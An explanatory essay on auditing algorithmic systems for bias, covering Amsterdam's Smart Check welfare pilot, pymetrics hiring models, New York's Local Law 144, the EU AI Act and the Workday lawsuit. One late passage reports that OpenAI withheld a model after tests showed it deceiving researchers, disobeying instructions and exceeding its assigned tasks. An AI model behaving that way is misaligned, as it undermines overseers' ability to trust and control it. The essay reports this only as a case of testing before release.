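Simulations depend on guesses about how people will behave, so an audit's results are worth comparing with what the system later did, though few organizations release enough data for that. Amsterdam's city government tested a welfare tool called Smart Check for bias, ran it on real applications in 2023, and let journalists examine the results. The hiring company pymetrics paid for an outside audit in 2020 and later gave researchers records of 4.2 million applications that its models had scored. Both systems passed tests before they went live, but in use they put at a disadvantage groups that the test results had suggested they would treat fairly.

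### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to find a real problem, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year.

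The technical details come mainly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to leave out proxies for them, such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect.

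The model learned from data on about 3,400 past investigations, and this data had two drawbacks. The city admitted that staff had applied the label "worth investigating" somewhat subjectively. More than half of the training cases also had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in the ordinary process.

### The city's definition of fairness

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The table shows this and three other measures for the first version of the model.

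| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the fourth, because a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes.

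The city's measure is easier to calculate because the city needs to investigate only the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing which of the others needed no investigation. But equal shares don't guarantee equal treatment of blameless applicants. The figures in the table imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's definition, but a blameless Dutch applicant would have had a 28 percent chance of being flagged and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 37 percent chance.

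### The first test and the repair

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

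The city also measured the errors of its own caseworkers, a comparison that organizations rarely make. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

To repair the model, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. Suppose the records contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western people, and staff labeled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating. To bring both groups to 50 percent, the developer counts each of the 40 Western cases as 50/40, or 1.25 cases, and each of the 60 non-Western cases as 50/60, or 0.83. Among the people not labeled as worth investigating, each Western person counts as 0.83 and each non-Western person as 1.25. Nationality and the label are then uncorrelated in the weighted data. This is a good correction if the original difference came from biased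 investigations, but if the difference was real, the model learns something false.

The repair worked by the city's measure, since the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the tool, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

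The repair also substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the repair increased that difference too. The city missed this because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children.

### Approval and objections

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The city used fewer variables and dropped age on the advice of the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes welfare recipients, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

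Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the repair. He argued that equal results by nationality could still hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. He also questioned whether a city should use past behavior to judge what its citizens will do. City officials thought the tests answered the main concern. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said of the reweighted model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

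### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows which groups were wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
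| First model, test without consequences | Non-Dutch, by 30 percent | Men, by 14 percent |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | No correction attempted |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 percent |

The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

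Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22 percent figure, and chance could explain it if the model wrongly flagged few people. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance would be about 16 percent. With rates of 20 and 24.4 percent, that probability would be about 3 percent.

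Privacy law also prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The city couldn't reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and some of its figures for the reweighted model differed from those it had published. Lighthouse found no sign of tampering and says the results were substantively the same.

A page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says instead that the pilot "yielded positive results" on the chosen measures and that the city council's concerns ended the project. This account is hard to reconcile with the pilot's figures, or with de Koning's statement that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating.

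### What a better test in Amsterdam could have caught

The city could have predicted that the model would flag too many people. Suppose a model flags 70 percent of the people worth investigating and 30 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 training cases, half of them worth investigating, it flags 350 people correctly and 150 wrongly, so 70 percent of its flags are right. Among 1,000 new applicants, of whom 7 percent are worth investigating, the same model flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly, so only 15 percent are right. It flags 328 applicants in total, where caseworkers would have flagged about 70.

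Lighthouse similarly concludes that the cutoff was too low for live applicants and that the city could easily have raised it. If the city had counted how many of a recent month's applications the final model flagged, it would have found the problem before anyone opened an investigation.

The reversal of the bias would have been harder to catch. Experts had reinvestigated the people flagged by the first model. If the city reused those results to judge the reweighted model, it had no expert verdict on people flagged only by the new model. A sounder test would have run the new model silently on fresh applications and had experts check its flags, again without consequences for applicants.

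If the model wrongly flags 10 percent of men and 12.2 percent of women, such a test needs about 6,400 applications for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is four times as many as in the pilot, or about a year's worth at the pilot's rate. De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. On these numbers, their request was reasonable, provided that no applicant faced an investigation because of an unproven score.

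Even a year of silent testing might not have explained the reversal. The pilot's pattern matched that of the caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. One possible reason is that the staff who decided which flags were mistakes may have applied different standards in the two tests. The city could have checked this by having two investigators judge the same sample of applications and comparing their verdicts.

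The Participation Council's main objection was to the city screening people this way at all, which no test would have answered. But canceling the tool didn't remove bias from the process, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

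### The 2020 audit of pymetrics

People who applied for jobs through pymetrics played short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from other players. The model recommended applicants who played like the staff. Employers were likely to reject the rest without a closer look.

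Before deploying a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. It deployed only models that met the four-fifths guideline for every group.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describes an audit of this process by researchers at Northeastern University. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

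The auditors examined the program files for seven completed models, only one of which came with its data. They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and didn't use race or sex to make predictions. They also tried to sabotage the process, for example by supplying manipulated data on an employer's staff. Every attempt ended with either a model that passed the bias test or no model. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

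The auditors acknowledged that they had not examined the company's yearly retests on real applicants, whether the games predicted job performance, or how models treated combinations of race and sex. They also warned that they couldn't directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. Its members had applied for other jobs and had volunteered their race and sex. The auditors considered the yearly retests a reasonable safeguard because pymetrics said it would replace any model that failed one.

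However, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues went further in the summary of their full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, stating that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The evidence supported this claim for the bias group, but the auditors had not tested it on live applicants.

### How pooling hides a failing job

Researchers at pymetrics later analyzed real applicants and found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) points out that this analysis reported only results combined across many jobs. US guidelines apply the four-fifths test to each job separately.

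An invented example shows why this matters. It has the same structure as one in Stanford HAI's article about the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. Each job in the invented example has 500 Black and 500 White applicants.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 (70%) | 300 (60%) | 1.17 |
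| Finance | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 550 (55%) | 600 (60%) | 0.92 |

The finance model clearly fails the four-fifths test, but the pooled figures pass. The warehouse model's higher recommendation rate for Black applicants doesn't help a Black applicant for the finance job. Pooling can hide a failure even when no model recommends Black applicants at a higher rate. If the models for nine equally large jobs recommend 60 percent of both groups, and the model for a tenth job of the same size recommends 30 percent of Black and 60 percent of White applicants, the pooled ratio is 0.95. The Berkeley admissions data showed the reverse, a gap in the pooled figures that disappeared within departments.

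### Results from 1,746 positions

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The average of the impact ratios for individual positions was lower, at 0.839 for Black applicants. Both figures are above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

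The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 percent. The correction compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × k/m.

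| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Luck can't explain most of the 82 positions that failed for Black applicants after correction. The Hispanic group is of similar size, so chance should have produced a similar number of failing positions for Hispanic applicants, but after the same correction there were six.

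These positions received 26 percent of applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants to them at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The 2020 audit left out combinations of race and sex, yet 44 percent of applications from Black women went to positions that showed adverse impact against Black women.

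#### Missing race data

About 60 percent of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Of the 1,746 positions, 974 had too little data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. If none of those 974 had adverse impact, the share of failing positions would be 4.7 percent instead of 10.6. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the failures. That is probably true of the total number, but the percentage could be too high or too low, because nobody knows whether the untested positions resemble the tested ones.

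The results also don't establish that the models broke the law or that they chose worse than employers would have without them. Stanford HAI says that these tools "increase racial bias", but the study contains no comparison with how the same employers would have screened the same applicants. It also has no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs.

### Rejection by one model after another

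The 2020 audit examined each model separately, so it couldn't detect people whom many models rejected. Applicants normally played pymetrics' games only once in 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for every job they applied for in that time. Forty-two models also served more than one employer, so some people who applied to two employers got the same score from the same model.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 20 people, were rejected every time.

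Any competent screener can be expected to reject some applicants repeatedly, because a weak candidate for one job is often a weak candidate for similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the excess may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. They cite the résumé experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which rejections by different employers were close to independent. But that experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be about equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail repeatedly. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants.

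A simulation provides more direct evidence. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 real applicants with 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But when the researchers considered only models for jobs that each person might plausibly have applied for, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

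### What a better test of pymetrics could have caught

The company had the means to analyze live applicants for each position. Its written procedure, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, already called for repeating the adverse impact test for every combination of position and location. The published evidence doesn't show whether the company failed to do this consistently, its retests missed the problem, or it replaced some of the failing models later in the four years.

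Retests are less useful for jobs with fewer applicants. The average position had 2,404 applications. At the overall proportions, about 342 of these would come from people who stated they were White and 86 from people who stated they were Black. If the model recommended 58.3 percent of the White applicants and exactly four-fifths of that rate for the Black applicants, the test statistic would be 1.95, just below the 1.96 needed for significance. An employer would therefore have to process all the applicants for an average-sized position before a borderline failure came close to statistical significance, and by then it would have rejected many of them.

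Testing before deployment can avoid some of that delay, but only if the test group resembles the people who will apply. The bias group contained equal proportions of each race, drawn from a general pool and matched for language, device and sometimes region. The Black and White people who apply for a particular finance job may differ from each other in ways that those in the general pool do not, so a model can pass a bias test on the general pool and still fail one on the applicants.

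Pymetrics could have run a better test with data it already had. Most of its games were the same for every job, so it could have tried each new finance model on people who had previously applied for finance jobs, preferably at the same employer. Pooling applicants from similar jobs is sound because the auditor still tests each model separately. The test would probably have caught some of the 82 failing positions, especially those with larger gaps. It would have worked less well for new kinds of jobs, or where employers had not let pymetrics ask about race.

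Repeated rejection was easier to test for. Before releasing a new model, the vendor could have scored a sample of past applicants with all its models, as it later did for the researchers, and counted how many people the new model would leave without any recommendation. Individual employers couldn't have done this because each saw only its own applicants.

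## Audit rules, auditors' access and what a failed test leads to

Amsterdam and pymetrics tested their systems by choice, but in July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if the tool has had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and summarizes these duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

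### What a New York audit measures

Under Local Law 144, the auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of its first months. The law allows an employer whose tool selects Black women at 40 percent of the rate of the most-selected group to publish that figure and keep using the tool unchanged, though other discrimination laws still apply.

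The New York law doesn't require stress testing, counterfactual evaluation or causal analysis. The auditor compares selection rates between groups without altering any applications or tracing a gap to its cause. The published impact ratio would therefore be 0.5 for both of the earlier screening rules, the one that used only names and the one that used only work records. A tool that scored applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1. The required audit also leaves out age and disability.

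### Few published audits, and mostly good results

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same model when only one of them needs an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell a violation from an exemption. The researchers call this situation null compliance.

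Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The researchers suspect that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones because bad results could attract lawsuits, as Consumer Reports explains in *New Research*. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 find ratios below 0.8. If 12 of the 60 employers with good results publish them, but only one of the 40 with bad results does, 12 of the 13 published audits, or 92 percent, will look good. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 published reports covering 116 audits, but even a complete collection of published reports can't correct for the unpublished ones.

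In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller also called the DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had found one compliance problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The DCWP had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It had relied on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that the DCWP has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

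An employer's incentives are easy to estimate. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation of $1,500 every day. If the DCWP catches one violator in 17, the expected penalty is at most about $32,000 a year. A discrimination lawsuit based on a bad published audit could cost far more. (The law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the true maximum could be higher.)

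### Testing duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more. It classifies most hiring software, and many systems used in education, credit and policing, as high-risk. Under Article 9, the provider, usually the developer, must test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks these rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

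Setting the threshold before testing is good practice, as the hospital example showed, but the Act lets the provider choose the threshold and doesn't require paired cases or causal analysis. For hiring software, Article 43 also lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, so a provider could satisfy itself with an easy test.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review reports that the original date was 2 August 2026 and that the delay covers systems used in employment, education and credit. The deadlines for some other high-risk systems moved to 2028.

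The amendment also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help auditors considerably, because they can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

### US law on unequal impact

The US federal government has retreated from disparate impact enforcement. Mills reports that an April 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC also plans to rescind its selection guidelines. Neither step changes Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government.

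Some states have become stricter. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. Since October, Connecticut employers have been unable to cite their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but this doesn't guarantee protection.

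#### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its tools. The court held that Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly count as the employers' agent if they had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing applicants to it, according to *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (Akin Gump, 2026). The judge rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

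In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed, holding that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. In November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

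Workday denies the claims and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if so, the tools could still use proxies for those traits. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and another plaintiff argues that gaps in employment can reveal an illness. An auditor with access to the tools could submit the same résumés with a different college or without the gap. Listing Morehouse could help or hurt a candidate, since the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favored candidates from Morehouse.

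The records have been less useful. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's court filings. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

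This comparison is weak evidence that the features have no effect. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, so about 92 percent of applications ended without an offer. If a feature raised older applicants' rejection rate from 92 to 95 percent, they would lose more than a third of their offers, but their accounts of mostly being rejected would sound the same. A proper comparison would need the ages and results of all applicants at both sets of employers, and would have to adjust for other differences between those employers.

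### What auditors can test with different access

The Workday dispute shows how much an auditor's conclusions depend on what the vendor and its customers hand over:

| Access | What the auditor can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Paired cases, stress tests, whether the tool recognizes stronger candidates | Selection rates among real applicants |
| Records of real applicants | Impact ratios for each job and, with later outcomes, some error rates | How a rejected applicant would have scored with one fact changed |
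| Model internals | Whether editing the model's representation of race changes its decisions | What happens to real applicants |
| Training data and code | Whether retrained copies fail in the same way | How recruiters use the scores |

More technical access doesn't always help an auditor. Calculating an impact ratio, for example, requires applicants' records, even if the auditor can inspect every number inside the model. *Null Compliance* reports that employers and their auditors in New York typically don't have direct access to a vendor's system or its training data. They often can't investigate the cause of a gap between groups, even though they can publish it.

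An auditor with query access also needs to know that the test version matches the one in use. Workday says that two companies built the three challenged features and that each customer configures them, so a test of one configuration may not apply to another. The auditor can check for a match by resubmitting a sample of last month's applications and comparing the new scores with those on record. Large differences would mean that the version or its settings had changed, or that the tool's scores vary from run to run.

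### Who chooses the auditor and the scope

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or in the outcome of the audit. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and three firms produced more than half of the published reports, according to AI Audits USA. A firm that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid disappointing its clients, although this isn't evidence that any firm has altered a result.

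An audit's scope can change its result even when the auditors are honest. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job. A filter first rejects everyone with a long gap in employment, which removes 40 men and 160 women. A scoring model then recommends half of those who remain, 180 men and 120 women. An audit of the scoring model alone would give an impact ratio of 1. An audit of the whole process would show that 45 percent of men and 30 percent of women got through, a ratio of 0.67. Both audits would be accurate, but the first leaves out the applicants the filter rejected. Similarly, the main limit of the 2020 pymetrics audit was that it left out live applicants.

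An auditor can guard against this by writing the audit's scope, which should start with everyone who applied, into the contract before seeing any data. The contract should also allow the auditor to publish an unfavorable result and to list anything the client refused to provide.

### A failed test that stopped a release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

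People had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so a test of ability alone would have favored releasing it. The case is good evidence that a test before deployment can change a commercial decision. However, OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and decided how to respond to the result. Without the pass mark and the full results, outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether the company would apply the same standard next time.

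### What makes a test binding

A test is binding if a failure obliges someone to act. The rules and decisions described here differ in who does the testing, who sets the pass mark and what follows a failure:

| Rule or decision | Who tests | Pass mark | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | An auditor the employer hires | None | The employer must publish the result but can keep using the tool |
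| EU AI Act, hiring software from December 2027 | The provider | The provider sets it in advance | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
| Title VII | No required test before use | No fixed legal threshold | Applicants can sue, and the employer must justify a proven disparate impact |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's own | OpenAI chose not to release the model |

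New York requires an outside auditor but sets no pass mark. OpenAI set its own pass mark and enforced it without an outside auditor's verdict. A stronger rule would require both an outside auditor and a pass mark, and would give someone other than the seller the power to stop the system. In Amsterdam, the official in charge of social affairs used that power to end the pilot.

A pass mark also gives employers a stronger reason to hide bad results. *Null Compliance* notes that federal law does not protect employers that publish an audit under a local law, so an honest report can be used as evidence against them. Legal protection for audited employers would encourage testing, but it could also let them use a narrow or friendly audit to avoid liability. Pymetrics passed its audit, and dozens of its positions later showed adverse impact. A safer compromise would protect an employer that finds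 a problem and fixes it by a deadline, while letting applicants sue over any harm the tool had already done.

These measures don't help if employers can disclose nothing. New York could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a violation that the city could detect without waiting for a complaint.
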